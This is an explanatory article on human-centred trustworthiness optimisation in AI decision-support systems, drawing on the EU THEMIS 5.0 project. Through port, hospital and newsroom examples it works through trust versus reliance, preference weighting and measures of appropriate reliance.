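# Human-centred trustworthiness optimisation in AI-supported decision support systems

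## What is being optimised, and for whom

Human-centred trustworthiness optimisation is the practice of assessing and adjusting an AI decision-support system so that it is accurate, robust and fair, and so that its users follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or warning before they decide. Clinicians, journalists and port planners use such systems. The practice takes its name from THEMIS 5.0, a European research project that began in October 2023, but most of the methods and evidence come from wider research on how people make decisions with AI.

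In a port, for example, a model might use a container ship's position and speed, along with the weather, to predict that the ship will arrive at 14:00. A planner then assigns it an afternoon berth, cranes and a crew to unload it. If the ship arrives at 19:00 instead, the berth stands empty for five hours while other ships may be waiting at anchor. Such software already exists. *ARRIVAL-X* (2025), a notice from the European Space Agency, describes a web application that combines ships' transponder signals with weather data to predict arrivals from 48 hours ahead down to the last six hours before berthing. The MISSION project, listed in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, compares predicted arrival times with data from ship operators and ports to find discrepancies in the schedule.

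The planner in this case is the operator, the person who uses the AI's output and makes or approves the decision. The planner, the model and the rules for combining them form a hybrid decision system. SINTEF's *THEMIS 5.0*, a project page from a Norwegian research institute, uses the term similarly, for systems that combine human expertise with AI. The port operates under the berth plan that the whole system produces, so testing only the model leaves out part of what produced the plan.

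### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the AI. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. These properties are called trustworthiness characteristics, and THEMIS 5.0 concentrates on accuracy, robustness and fairness. For the arrival model, accuracy is how close the predicted times are to the real ones. Robustness is how well the predictions hold up in a storm, or when a ship's transponder drops out. Fairness is harder to define in a port, but small shipping lines could reasonably complain if the model made larger errors for them than for large lines, and so caused them to lose their berths more often.

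Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice. It often accompanies trust, but a planner at the end of a long shift may follow a model they doubt because checking takes time. Another may trust the model and still add two hours to every arrival time out of habit. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat, however, people who knew how reliable the aid was both trusted it more and relied on it more than people who did not. The link between trust and reliance evidently varies with the setting, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor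 substitute for a record of what operators did.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Bauhs and Cooke defined "trust calibration" as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. In the same year, Lee and Moray used the term for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the later literature, and note that writers often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

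Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the port there are four combinations.

| | The planner follows the prediction | The planner rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is right | The berth is ready when the ship arrives | The ship arrives and has to wait, although the planner had good advice |
| The prediction is wrong | The berth stands idle, or another ship still occupies it | The planner avoids the model's mistake |

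Reliance is appropriate in the top left and bottom right cells. The bottom left cell is over-reliance, which the literature since Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article often calls misuse, and the top right is under-reliance, or disuse. The table leaves out what the planner thought beforehand. A planner who already expected the ship at 14:00 and then reads 14:00 on the screen has not really relied on the AI. The standard measures (relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance) therefore count only cases in which either the operator's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

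Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, fills the bottom left cell. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the concern to studies of early computer decision aids, whose users tended to over-trust the advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. In the same review, they cite the opposite failure, operators' under-trust of information from control systems, as one factor in several accidents, including a train accident in Baltimore.

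### Why more trust, or a better model, may not help

A little arithmetic shows why raising trust cannot be the aim in itself. Suppose the planner has only two options, to hold the berth for the ship or to release it, and the model recommends one of them. Let *p* be the share of the model's advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the planner follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the planner rejects. With two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision, so the share of right decisions is

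D = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If a model gives the right advice for 80 ships in 100, and a planner follows 90% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice, the planner makes 72 + 12 = 84 right decisions, more than the model would alone. If the planner alone would also have made fewer than 84, the pair shows complementarity, meaning they decide better together than either would separately. If the port then runs a campaign to raise trust in the model, and the planner now follows 95% of the right advice but rejects only 30% of the wrong advice, the total falls to 76 + 6 = 82. A planner who trusts the model completely accepts all its advice and makes 80 right decisions, the same as the model.

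Suppose a system's advice is right 80% of the time. A planner who follows only 60% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice makes 60 right decisions in 100, whereas accepting everything would give 80. At this accuracy, following one percentage point more of the right advice makes up for rejecting four points less of the wrong advice. Building trust therefore helps an operator who turns down good advice too often and harms one who was already telling good advice from bad. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which few ports or hospitals would accept.

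The same formula shows how a more accurate model can leave decisions no better. If a new model is right for 90 ships in 100 and the planner behaves exactly as before, right decisions rise from 84 to 87. But if the planner sees fewer errors and so checks less, rejecting only 30% of the wrong advice, the total is 81 + 3 = 84, the same as with the old model. Such a change in behaviour is plausible. Knee and Schryver, as summarised by Mehrotra and colleagues, thought that an intelligent machine's consistent, reliable performance on tasks the operator does not fully understand could encourage "blind reliance".

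The gain can disappear even if the planner stays just as careful. With the old model, the planner caught 12 of the 20 errors. If the new model corrects ten of those 12, it removes only errors that the planner was already catching. The planner still misses the other eight errors and still rejects the same eight pieces of good advice, so the total stays at 84. An improvement may also be too small to affect the decision. If a port assigns berths in six-hour blocks, cutting the average error from 50 minutes to 30 will seldom move a ship from one block to another.

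### THEMIS 5.0

THEMIS 5.0, in full "Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support", is a research and innovation action under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Maggioli, the Italian company that coordinates the project, gives a budget of €7,994,610 and a term of 36 months, from October 2023 to September 2026, on its page *THEMIS 5.0*. The page lists 18 organisations from ten countries, among them IBM in France, the University of Southampton and KU Leuven. Three others represent the sectors in which the project planned its trials: the Medical University of Plovdiv for healthcare, the Athens-Macedonian Press Agency for media, and Fundación Valenciaport for ports. SINTEF counts 16 partners, perhaps because it excludes two British organisations that CORDIS lists as partners that did not sign the grant agreement.

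*THEMIS*, a page from IT Innovation, the Southampton centre responsible for the risk modelling, sets out four objectives. The project aimed to draw out users' needs and moral values, and their organisation's criteria for success. It would use a risk assessment to evaluate and improve fairness, accuracy and robustness. It would also explain to users how trustworthy the AI's support is, using indicators that flag anomalies, and propose actions to reduce the risks. The partners planned to build these functions into a software platform with a conversational agent, and they published a four-stage procedure, the Trustworthiness Optimisation Process, to go with it.

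CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the official summary of the project's first 18 months, lists increased trust among the expected benefits for users and credits the project's workshops with helping to define "what makes AI feel trustworthy in practice". The arithmetic above is a reason for caution, because a system can feel trustworthy when its error rate does not justify that feeling. The project would need to show that operators' decisions had improved as well as their opinion of the AI.

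The project's planned end date has passed. EPTA's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, an entry in the project list of a network for parliamentary technology assessment, and Maggioli both give September 2026, while Fundación Valenciaport's *THEMIS 5.0* gives November 2026. The team published THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) on the project's website on 2 December 2026, but a blog post is weak evidence that the grant is still running.

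The main late output of THEMIS 5.0 is a policy brief with 22 recommendations, which the partners released in full and short versions in September 2026. THEMIS 5.0's *Policy Brief* (2026) introduces it. The project's results page on CORDIS lists eight public deliverables and four publications, including a plan for the pilots and a method for evaluating them, but no evaluation and no final report. The official summary covers only the first 18 months, to March 2025. On this record, THEMIS 5.0 offers concepts, procedures and software designs, but evidence on whether such methods improve decisions has to come from elsewhere. Some of the work continues in FAITH, a four-year project that began in 2024 and plans larger pilots.

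### What a team can adjust

A team that wants better decisions from a hybrid decision system can change four things.

- The model. Developers can retrain it, give it better data or correct its errors for a particular group of ships or patients. This raises *p* in the formula above. THEMIS 5.0 designed a component for the purpose, which updates AI models and puts them back into service.
- The rule that sends cases to people. A port might let the software assign berths on calm days and pass every storm arrival to a planner. SINTEF took on this part of the project, with tools to shift the balance between human and AI according to the demands and risks of each situation.
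- The interface. The screen can show a single time, a range of times, a confidence score, an explanation or a warning. Mehrotra and colleagues list confidence scores, explanations, warning signals and the communication of uncertainty among the means that researchers have tried, and the hope in each case is to raise *a* and *b* together.
- The operator's training and working conditions. A planner who has seen the model fail knows better when to doubt it, and one with ten minutes per ship can check more than one with thirty seconds. Engineers in the 1980s already answered operators' under-trust with training and simulation programmes.

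These adjustments affect one another. Planners who have learned over a year that the model's estimates run late in fog will keep correcting for fog after retraining has fixed the problem, and their corrections will then introduce errors. A team that changes the model therefore has to review the screen and the planners' training too.

The last item on the list also broadens the definition of trustworthiness. In their policy brief, the THEMIS 5.0 partners argue that trustworthiness depends on governance, organisational readiness, user skills and operational practices as well as technical performance. In *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026*, a workshop supported by the project, Følstad, Mentzas and colleagues (2026) likewise include business and societal implications alongside technical attributes, over the system's whole lifetime. User skills are not a property of the software. The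 broader definition makes sense if the assessment covers the hybrid decision system, including the people in it, but the resulting score should then not be presented as a score for the model.

### Whose aims count

The people around a decision-support system want different things from it. The planner answers for a bad plan, and may prefer a model that warns early about doubtful arrivals, even if it also raises false alarms. The port authority wants full berths and short queues. Developers often judge a prediction model by its average error, which counts a ship one hour early and a ship one hour late as equal mistakes, even though the early ship waits at anchor at its owner's expense and the late one leaves a crane crew idle at the port's expense. The shipowner is affected by the plan without ever seeing the planner's screen, much as a patient is affected by a diagnosis. Organisations, unlike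 the others, can also use trustworthiness assessments to demonstrate that they meet legal requirements, which the project's tools should help them do, according to CORDIS.

THEMIS 5.0 began with the user's priorities. Its conversational agent, the Persona Analyser, built by the Greek company ATC, asks people how they would rank fairness, accuracy and robustness, and explains technical concepts with everyday examples. ATC reports in *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* that non-technical users often struggle with the trade-offs between technical properties and so cannot rank them with confidence. It adds that bias can enter when users translate their organisation's goals into measurable targets.

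Even a confident ranking may not reflect the values of everyone the system affects. THEMIS 5.0's stated objective on CORDIS is that users should be able to "embed their own values and norms" in AI systems, but a clinician who does so also determines how the system treats patients, who may hold other values. The project partners' later brief partly addresses this by recommending that developers involve employees and other affected people throughout development and use, and define fairness for each use case instead of applying one universal score. Involving these people reveals disagreements, but someone still has to decide whose preference prevails when, for example, a port can shorten its queues overall only by making small ships wait longer.

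A team first finds out what operators need, then measures whether they rely on the right advice and how much they trust and understand the system. Next, it scores the system, chooses among possible improvements, decides which cases go to a person, and designs how the advice appears. It tests the operator and the AI together before release and keeps monitoring both once the system is in use.

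## Finding out what operators need

To find out what operators need, a team identifies who uses the system and whom its decisions affect, observes how people make those decisions, collects requirements, turns them into measurable targets and records the results. The Trustworthiness Optimisation Process (TOP), a procedure from THEMIS 5.0, covers most of this work in its first stage, Identify, which is followed by Assess, Explore and Enhance. In *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025) divide Identify into five parts: describing the system and its surroundings, gathering technical details, linking each component to metrics and possible remedies, deriving risks, and documenting the results. They revised the procedure after consulting 22 experts in fields including AI research, risk management, law and ethics, and used it to analyse AI systems at a port,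 a hospital and a media organisation.

### Who uses the system, and how they decide

Fikardos and colleagues want managers, lawyers, engineers, domain experts and users to contribute. Together, these people provide information about the organisation's rules, legal duties, performance targets and agreements with suppliers, how someone might misuse the system, and users' preferences about trustworthiness.

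A tool's users are not always obvious. The Danish Board of Technology, which organised the project's workshops, describes the THEMIS tool as decision support for developers of AI products, whereas ATC built the Persona Analyser for end users. A developer may want to know which retraining method to try, while a planner may want to know whether to believe the arrival time on the screen. A team that treats them as one group will collect requirements that fit neither. The team also has to ask who waits, who pays and who receives the treatment, in order to find people who are affected without using the software, such as shipowners and patients.

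Observation shows where the AI's output enters the work. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, borrowed customer journey mapping to do this. They drew the buyer's path from search to delivery on a Norwegian website for second-hand goods and marked the points where AI played a part. This narrowed their assessment from the whole platform to its product recommender.

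In a port, the map would run from the first arrival estimate to when the crane crew starts work. An observer would note what the planner knows before seeing the prediction, whom they phone to check it, and when they can no longer change the plan. If the planner has to book the crew a day ahead, better predictions in the last six hours before arrival will not help with that booking. In an interview, the planner might still ask for "more accuracy" without mentioning the deadline. The five parts of TOP's first stage rely on what people report and on existing documents, so a team using it should also observe operators at work.

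### The port, the hospital and the newsroom

The Danish Board of Technology planned two rounds of workshops. In the first, users, developers and providers of AI tools from health, news and transport logistics would work out core principles with AI experts. The second would focus on cancer, disinformation and port management, and let participants try a prototype. CORDIS reports that the project also tested chatbot prototypes in "living labs" and used the results to write personas, fictional users who represent different attitudes to AI.

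The number of participants is unclear because the same CORDIS summary gives "over 270" in one passage and 188 in another, both across eight countries. The smaller number may cover only some of the activities, but the summary does not explain the difference. It also does not break either number down by occupation, so the requests below could come from a large group of port operators or a handful.

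The port's system mainly predicts when vessels will arrive, so that the port can plan its operations. It uses XGBoost, which makes predictions from tables of numbers and categories by building many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of the project's partners, report that port operators stressed the need for a model that stays stable when conditions change. The operators also warned against favouring particular vessels or companies.

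A team could turn the first request into a limit on the average error in storms, and the second into a limit on the difference between the average errors for small and large shipping lines. Each target needs a number, a set of ships to measure it on and a definition of terms such as "storm". Without these, the developer and the planner could disagree about whether the model has met the target.

Descriptions of the hospital's system vary. Fikardos and colleagues mention several models related to a patient's treatment plan, at least one of which classifies images. Følstad (2024), in *Ethics and Trust from a Human-Centric Perspective*, calls the task personalised risk prediction. Either way, the clinician decides what to do for the patient. Clinicians told the project that they needed high overall accuracy, both for patients' safety and because later decisions and research depend on stable predictions.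 They also wanted to be able to tell genuine medical variation from algorithmic bias.

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 older patients have a certain cancer, as do 50 of its 1,000 younger patients. A good model will flag more of the older patients because more of them are ill, so a target that required equal numbers of warnings in both groups would penalise correct predictions. But if the model finds 90 of the 100 cancers in older patients and only 35 of the 50 in younger ones, its detection rates are 90% and 70%, and the difference in how common the disease is cannot by itself explain that gap. A better target would therefore limit the gap in detection rates.

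Even this gap might have a medical cause, if tumours are harder to see in younger patients' scans, or it might come from too few young patients in the training data. Ruston McAleer and Borotis describe a Fairness Evaluator, still in development when they wrote, that would explain in words whether a disparity comes from the data, the modelling choices or the context. Clinicians would need that explanation to choose a remedy, because more training data may not help much if the tumours barely show up on the scans.

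The media organisation uses large language models to predict whether an item is fake news or disinformation, and a journalist then judges the item. Journalists pointed out that accuracy varies across languages. An overall score can hide this. If a model is right about 92% of 900 English articles and 70% of 100 Greek ones, its overall accuracy is 89.8%, which is of little use to a journalist checking Greek articles. The newsroom therefore needs a separate target for each language. THEMIS 5.0 planned to report accuracy for the whole system, for groups, and for individual cases. Misclassification detectors such as SafetyCage are suited to the individual cases.

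The sources disagree about what the port wanted most. Fikardos and colleagues say it was more interested in fairness and explainability, and do not list robustness among its priorities. Their account draws on four representatives across all three organisations, while Ruston McAleer and Borotis draw on the project's wider work with users. Both accounts say fairness mattered to the port, but the first would lead a developer to work on explanations and the second on handling storms. The accounts are closer on the hospital and the newsroom. Fikardos and colleagues list fairness, robustness and accuracy for the hospital, and fairness and accuracy for the newsroom.

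Users' answers also depend on which characteristics they are offered. According to CORDIS, the workshops highlighted transparency, safety and ethical behaviour as essential, yet the Persona Analyser prompts users to prioritise fairness, accuracy and robustness. In *Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection*, Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues report on 17 workshops in which 75 media professionals judged how badly various failures of a fact-checking assistant would hurt their business. They rated the impact of a privacy failure "very high", because journalists might feed the tool unpublished reports and confidential documents, and failures of fairness, or of accuracy and robustness, "high". Offering them only fairness, accuracy and robustness would have missed privacy, their greatest concern, so it is safer to let people name what matters to them before asking them to rank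 anything.

### The four documentation cards

In TOP, the team records its findings on four kinds of card, which are structured forms that the later stages use. Data cards, model cards and use case cards already existed in the literature. Fikardos and colleagues added method cards, which list possible remedies. The last column below gives invented entries for the port's arrival model.

| Card | What it holds | Possible entry |
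|---|---|---|
| Use case | The purpose, functions, requirements, objectives, risks and limitations of the whole system, and the people involved | Planners book crane crews 24 hours before arrival |
| Data (one per dataset) | How the organisation collects, stores and processes the data, with samples, descriptions of the variables and known limitations | Transponder signals often drop out in heavy weather |
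| Model (one per model) | The type of model, its hardware needs, training and testing, metrics, intended outputs and known shortcomings | XGBoost; average error 90 minutes, rising to five hours in storms |
| Method (one per characteristic) | Techniques that might improve the characteristic, with their requirements, code, metrics, limitations and conflicts | Add simulated signal gaps to the training data; may reduce accuracy in calm weather |

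The team can fill in the cards gradually. A port that has not yet built its model can complete the use case card and the data cards, but can list only remedies that work on data. Someone has to update the cards after any change to the system, or the next assessment will describe an outdated model.

The quality of a card depends on who fills it in. In the study by Tokas and colleagues, three researchers and the company that ran the marketplace each assessed the recommender with ALTAI, the EU's voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI. One researcher's answers gave a transparency score of zero, those of the other two gave about 3, and the company's gave about 4. The researchers attribute the variation partly to differences in expertise, interpretation and assumptions, and to limited access to documents. The company had bought the recommender ready-made, so it could not answer every question about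 it.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model will have the same trouble with its data and model cards. It can ask the supplier for missing details before signing the contract and should mark whatever remains unknown. Tokas and colleagues also want assessments to record assumptions and uncertainty. A later reader could then at least tell whether a low score reflects a bad system or an assessor who lacked the documents.

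### From preferences to weights

Improving one characteristic can make another worse, so the team needs to know how much each one matters. In TOP, each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents the preferences of the organisation or its supervisors. The weights add up to 1, and the team later uses them to rank possible improvements. Fikardos and colleagues do not prescribe a way to obtain the weights.

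THEMIS 5.0 collects preferences through the Persona Analyser. ATC first planned an agent that would predict people's preferences from their user profiles, but later described one that asks users directly. Users said they wanted the questioning to be unobtrusive, and a short summary with details available on request. The agent therefore reports their preferences in plain words, for example that a researcher puts fairness before robustness.

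A ranking of criteria is easy to check, but it does not determine their weights. A planner who ranks robustness first, accuracy second and fairness third could hold weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, or of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. One convention is to average all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which for three criteria gives about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These weights depend only on the order, so they would be the same whether the planner cared a great deal about the difference or barely at all.

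Pairwise comparison requires more from the planner, who compares two criteria at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose the planner says robustness is twice as important as accuracy, and accuracy twice as important as fairness. Robustness should then be four times as important as fairness, and the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

People are seldom so consistent. If the planner says that robustness is eight times as important as fairness, the three answers contradict one another. A common remedy is to multiply each criterion's three ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1, and take the cube root:

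- robustness: ∛(1 × 2 × 8) ≈ 2.52
- accuracy: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1
- fairness: ∛(⅛ × ½ × 1) ≈ 0.40

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. A large contradiction between the planner's answers is a reason to ask again, because the planner may have misunderstood a question. The method also becomes tiring as the list grows, from three comparisons for three criteria to 21 for seven.

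A deeper problem with both methods is that "importance" has no fixed meaning until someone says how much of each thing is on offer. Swing weighting deals with this by asking about specific improvements. Suppose the developers believe they could achieve any of the following.

| Criterion | Now | Best achievable | Planner's points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: average error in storms | 5 hours | 3 hours | 100 | 0.50 |
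| Accuracy: average error overall | 90 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 | 0.30 |
| Fairness: gap between small and large lines | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 | 0.20 |

The planner imagines a model with the three values in the "Now" column and chooses the one improvement they most want. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the planner scores the others relative to it. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the weights.

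Suppose the developers find they can cut the storm error only to four and a half hours. This is a quarter of the improvement they promised, so it is worth 25 points if the planner values each half hour equally. The total falls to 125, and the weights become 0.20 for robustness, 0.48 for accuracy and 0.32 for fairness. Robustness has dropped from first place to last, although the planner's values have not changed.

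In TOP, users state their preferences in the first stage, but the team does not test possible improvements until the third, so users answer before anyone knows how large those improvements would be. A careful team would treat the first answers as provisional and ask the planner again after testing the options.

### The Ethical Compass

CORDIS reports that the project introduced an "Ethical Compass Methodology", which lets AI systems adapt to users' individual ethical preferences and draws on three theories. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, deontological ethics by duties and rules, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. A planner with utilitarian leanings might let a large ship go ahead of others if this cut the total waiting time, while one who focuses on duties might insist on serving ships in the order they booked. A planner guided by virtue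 ethics would act as an honest and fair-minded person would, which is harder to express as a metric.

A related model from one of the project's partners, the Institute of Philosophy & Technology, suggests how the conversation might go. *ME.So.T.IS* (2022) describes an "ethical compass" that uses the same three theories and a personalised Socratic dialogue, in which questions lead people to examine their own values. The institute does not mention THEMIS 5.0 there, so the connection is inferred from the shared name, theories and partner.

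If the two are connected, the compass has two aims that are hard to reconcile, because Socratic coaching is meant to improve people's moral reasoning and may change their minds, while adapting a system to their preferences takes those preferences as given. A team would have to decide whether to use the answers from before or after the dialogue. The public descriptions also leave out the main technical step, which is turning an answer about duty or welfare into a change in a model or a weight.

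Adapting the system to each planner raises a further difficulty when they share the work. If the morning planner gives more weight to total waiting time and the evening planner to booking order, a small ship's place in the queue could depend on which shift it arrives in. Følstad's presentation refers instead to optimising for the preferences of user groups. That would give both shifts the same settings, but the planners would first have to agree on them.

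### Limits of stated preferences

All these methods assume that people understand what they are choosing between, but ATC found that non-technical users often struggle to. It proposes a tool that would combine generative AI with other techniques to extract constraints and objectives from an organisation's documents and datasets, and to express technical properties as examples tied to business targets and risks. The tool would also identify the missing safeguards likely to help most. Users would have less of the translation work to do themselves, and ATC sees a risk of bias in that work. The tool is still only a plan, and its choice of examples could also introduce bias. For example, a story about a small firm that loses its berth may win more support for fairness than a statistic would.

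Wording can change people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 deaths, most chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. A planner might similarly give different weights to a model that "places 95 ships in 100 correctly" and one that "sends 5 ships in 100 to the wrong berth". To check for this, the team can ask the same question in both forms some days apart. If the answers differ, the team can see whether the difference changes which improvement ranks first. The exact weights matter little if the ranking stays the same, as it often will.

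Asking operators better questions cannot settle conflicts between their values and the rights of the people affected by their decisions. Suppose a clinician gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.2. A simple weighted score will then favour a model that misses more cancers in patients from an ethnic minority if its overall accuracy is sufficiently higher. The clinician may hold this preference sincerely and consistently. But nobody asked those patients how they would weigh accuracy against fairness, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects their right not to suffer discrimination.

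TOP offers a partial safeguard, because the team records legal requirements in the first stage and can exclude any improvement that would violate them before it applies the weights. A hospital could therefore set a maximum gap in detection rates between groups and reject any change that exceeds it, even if the change improves accuracy. According to CORDIS, the project also produced a template and guidance that organisations can use on their own to assess legal and ethical risks. These safeguards work best where the law gives a clear rule, but it rarely specifies how large a gap in detection rates is acceptable. If clinicians choose the limit themselves, it will again reflect their preferences, so patients would have to take part in setting it. CORDIS reports that the successor project, FAITH, involves affected communities as well as users and experts in designing and validating its systems.

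## Measuring whether operators rely on the right advice

Researchers usually measure reliance with a sequential test. The operator studies a case and records a decision, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. The researcher checks both decisions and the advice against the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this procedure.

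In a sequential test, the operator's first decision shows what they would have done without the advice, but recording it may change what they do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people can anchor on their first answer, and note that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's output appears. The test could therefore make operators look more stubborn than they are at work. A concurrent test, which shows the advice from the start, is closer to ordinary use, but the researcher can no longer tell an operator who adopted the AI's answer from one who would have reached it anyway.

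### Counting right and wrong answers

When a decision has two options, a person's first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Researchers differ over which patterns to count. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the "traditional" view, which compares the final decision with the advice and leaves out the first decision. Another ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), measures from Schemmer and colleagues that use only four of the eight patterns. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which sorts all eight patterns by whether the technology led people towards the right answer or away from it.

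Suppose a port tests its planners on 1,000 past arrivals. For each ship, a planner first decides whether to hold or release the berth, and the AI recommends one or the other. The planner's first decision and the AI's advice are both right for 700 ships. Only the planner is right for 100, only the AI for 150, and neither for 50. The planner alone is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. Because there are two options, they disagree only on the 250 ships where exactly one of them is right. For simplicity, assume that planners never change an answer when the AI agrees with it.

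Two planners could start from these numbers and handle the disagreements differently. The table compares a cautious planner with a deferential one.

| First decision and advice | Ships | Cautious planner's final decisions | Deferential planner's final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 right | 700 right |
| Only the planner right | 100 | 60 right, 40 wrong | 30 right, 70 wrong |
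| Only the AI right | 150 | 105 right, 45 wrong | 135 right, 15 wrong |
| Both wrong | 50 | 50 wrong | 50 wrong |
| Total right | | 865 | 865 |

The common measures of reliance all come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Cautious | Deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 895/1,000 = 89.5% | 955/1,000 = 95.5% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 145/250 = 58% | 205/250 = 82% |
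| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 90/150 = 60% | 120/150 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 45/850 = 5.3% | 15/850 = 1.8% |
| RAIR | Switches to right advice ÷ cases in which only the AI was right at first | 105/150 = 0.70 | 135/150 = 0.90 |
| RSR | Right first answers kept ÷ cases in which only the operator was right at first | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |

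The agreement rate is high for both planners mainly because they and the AI already agreed about 750 ships. The switch rate excludes those ships, but it rises with every move towards the AI, whether the advice is right or wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance are measured against the right answer, but 50 of the cautious planner's 90 cases of over-reliance are ships that the planner had got wrong before seeing the advice. RSR excludes these cases, so it measures more directly how often the AI's advice led the planner to abandon a right answer.

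RAIR and RSR are less precise because they use only part of the data. In a test with 100 ships, RSR would be calculated from about ten of them, so test size matters a great deal.

Researchers have no standard set of measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR, while 8 each reported under-reliance, agreement and switching. Twenty of the studies tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, so their results may be a poor guide to how an experienced planner or radiologist would behave.

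Arrival times need a different treatment, because a planner can move part of the way towards the AI's prediction. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

A planner who expects a ship at 16:00, reads 14:00 on the screen and settles on 14:30 has moved one and a half hours out of two, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Like the switch rate, this weight does not show whether the planner was right to move. To calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) for such estimates, the port has to define a right answer, such as the correct six-hour berth slot. With more than two slots, the planner and the AI can choose different wrong slots, and the planner can settle on one that neither chose at first.

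### Equal accuracy from different behaviour

Because the agreed answers stay the same, final accuracy in the port example depends only on RAIR and RSR:

final accuracy = 0.700 + 0.150 × RAIR + 0.100 × RSR.

This gives 0.700 + 0.105 + 0.060 for the cautious planner and 0.700 + 0.135 + 0.030 for the deferential one, or 86.5% in both cases. Each achieves complementarity, which requires that

final accuracy > the higher of the operator's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone.

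Here the higher of the two is the AI's 85%. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Schemmer and colleagues' framework defines appropriate reliance only where the human-AI pair achieves complementarity.

A planner who always chose correctly between the two answers would be right for 95% of ships, since both answers are wrong for the other 50. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes reporting the distance from this maximum as "regret". Both planners have a regret of 8.5 percentage points. Lee also proposes counting the right decisions that an operator changes to wrong ones after seeing the advice. The cautious planner makes 40 such changes and the deferential planner makes 70.

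Each planner still makes 135 wrong decisions, so a shipowner has no obvious reason to prefer one to the other. The difference matters more to the port, especially if the AI gets worse. A faulty update could lower the AI's accuracy to 75%, so that the planner and the AI are both right for 650 ships, only the planner for 150, only the AI for 100 and neither for 100. If the planners keep the same RAIR and RSR, the cautious one makes 650 + 70 + 90 = 810 right decisions and the deferential one 650 + 90 + 45 = 785. The cautious planner still does better than the planner or the AI would alone, while the deferential planner now does worse than with no AI.

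Schoeffer and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They look at overrides, which are final decisions that go against the advice. An override is correct if the advice was wrong, and wrong if the advice was right. The AI's accuracy is the share of cases in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override it. Final accuracy is the share in which they follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. Subtracting one from the other gives

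final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with overrides as shares of all cases. The cautious planner makes 60 correct overrides and 45 wrong ones, and the deferential planner 30 and 15. Both improve on the AI by 15 ships in 1,000. A person therefore adds to the AI's accuracy whenever correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, even if many errors of both kinds remain.

Accuracy can also rise simply because people follow the AI more often. Suppose a planner overrides 20% of the advice at random, and the AI is right 85% of the time. The planner is then right in 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. If a new screen leads the planner to override only 10%, still at random, accuracy rises to 78%. A study that reported only accuracy would show a gain of seven points, even though the planner is no better at spotting bad advice. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want studies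 of such changes to report both reliance and decision quality.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Counting errors can suggest the wrong remedy. A third planner at the port with an RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.50 would make 700 + 90 + 50 = 840 right decisions. Accepting all the advice would give 850, so this planner seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet the planner would follow wrong advice for 100 ships and reject right advice for only 60, which looks like over-reliance.

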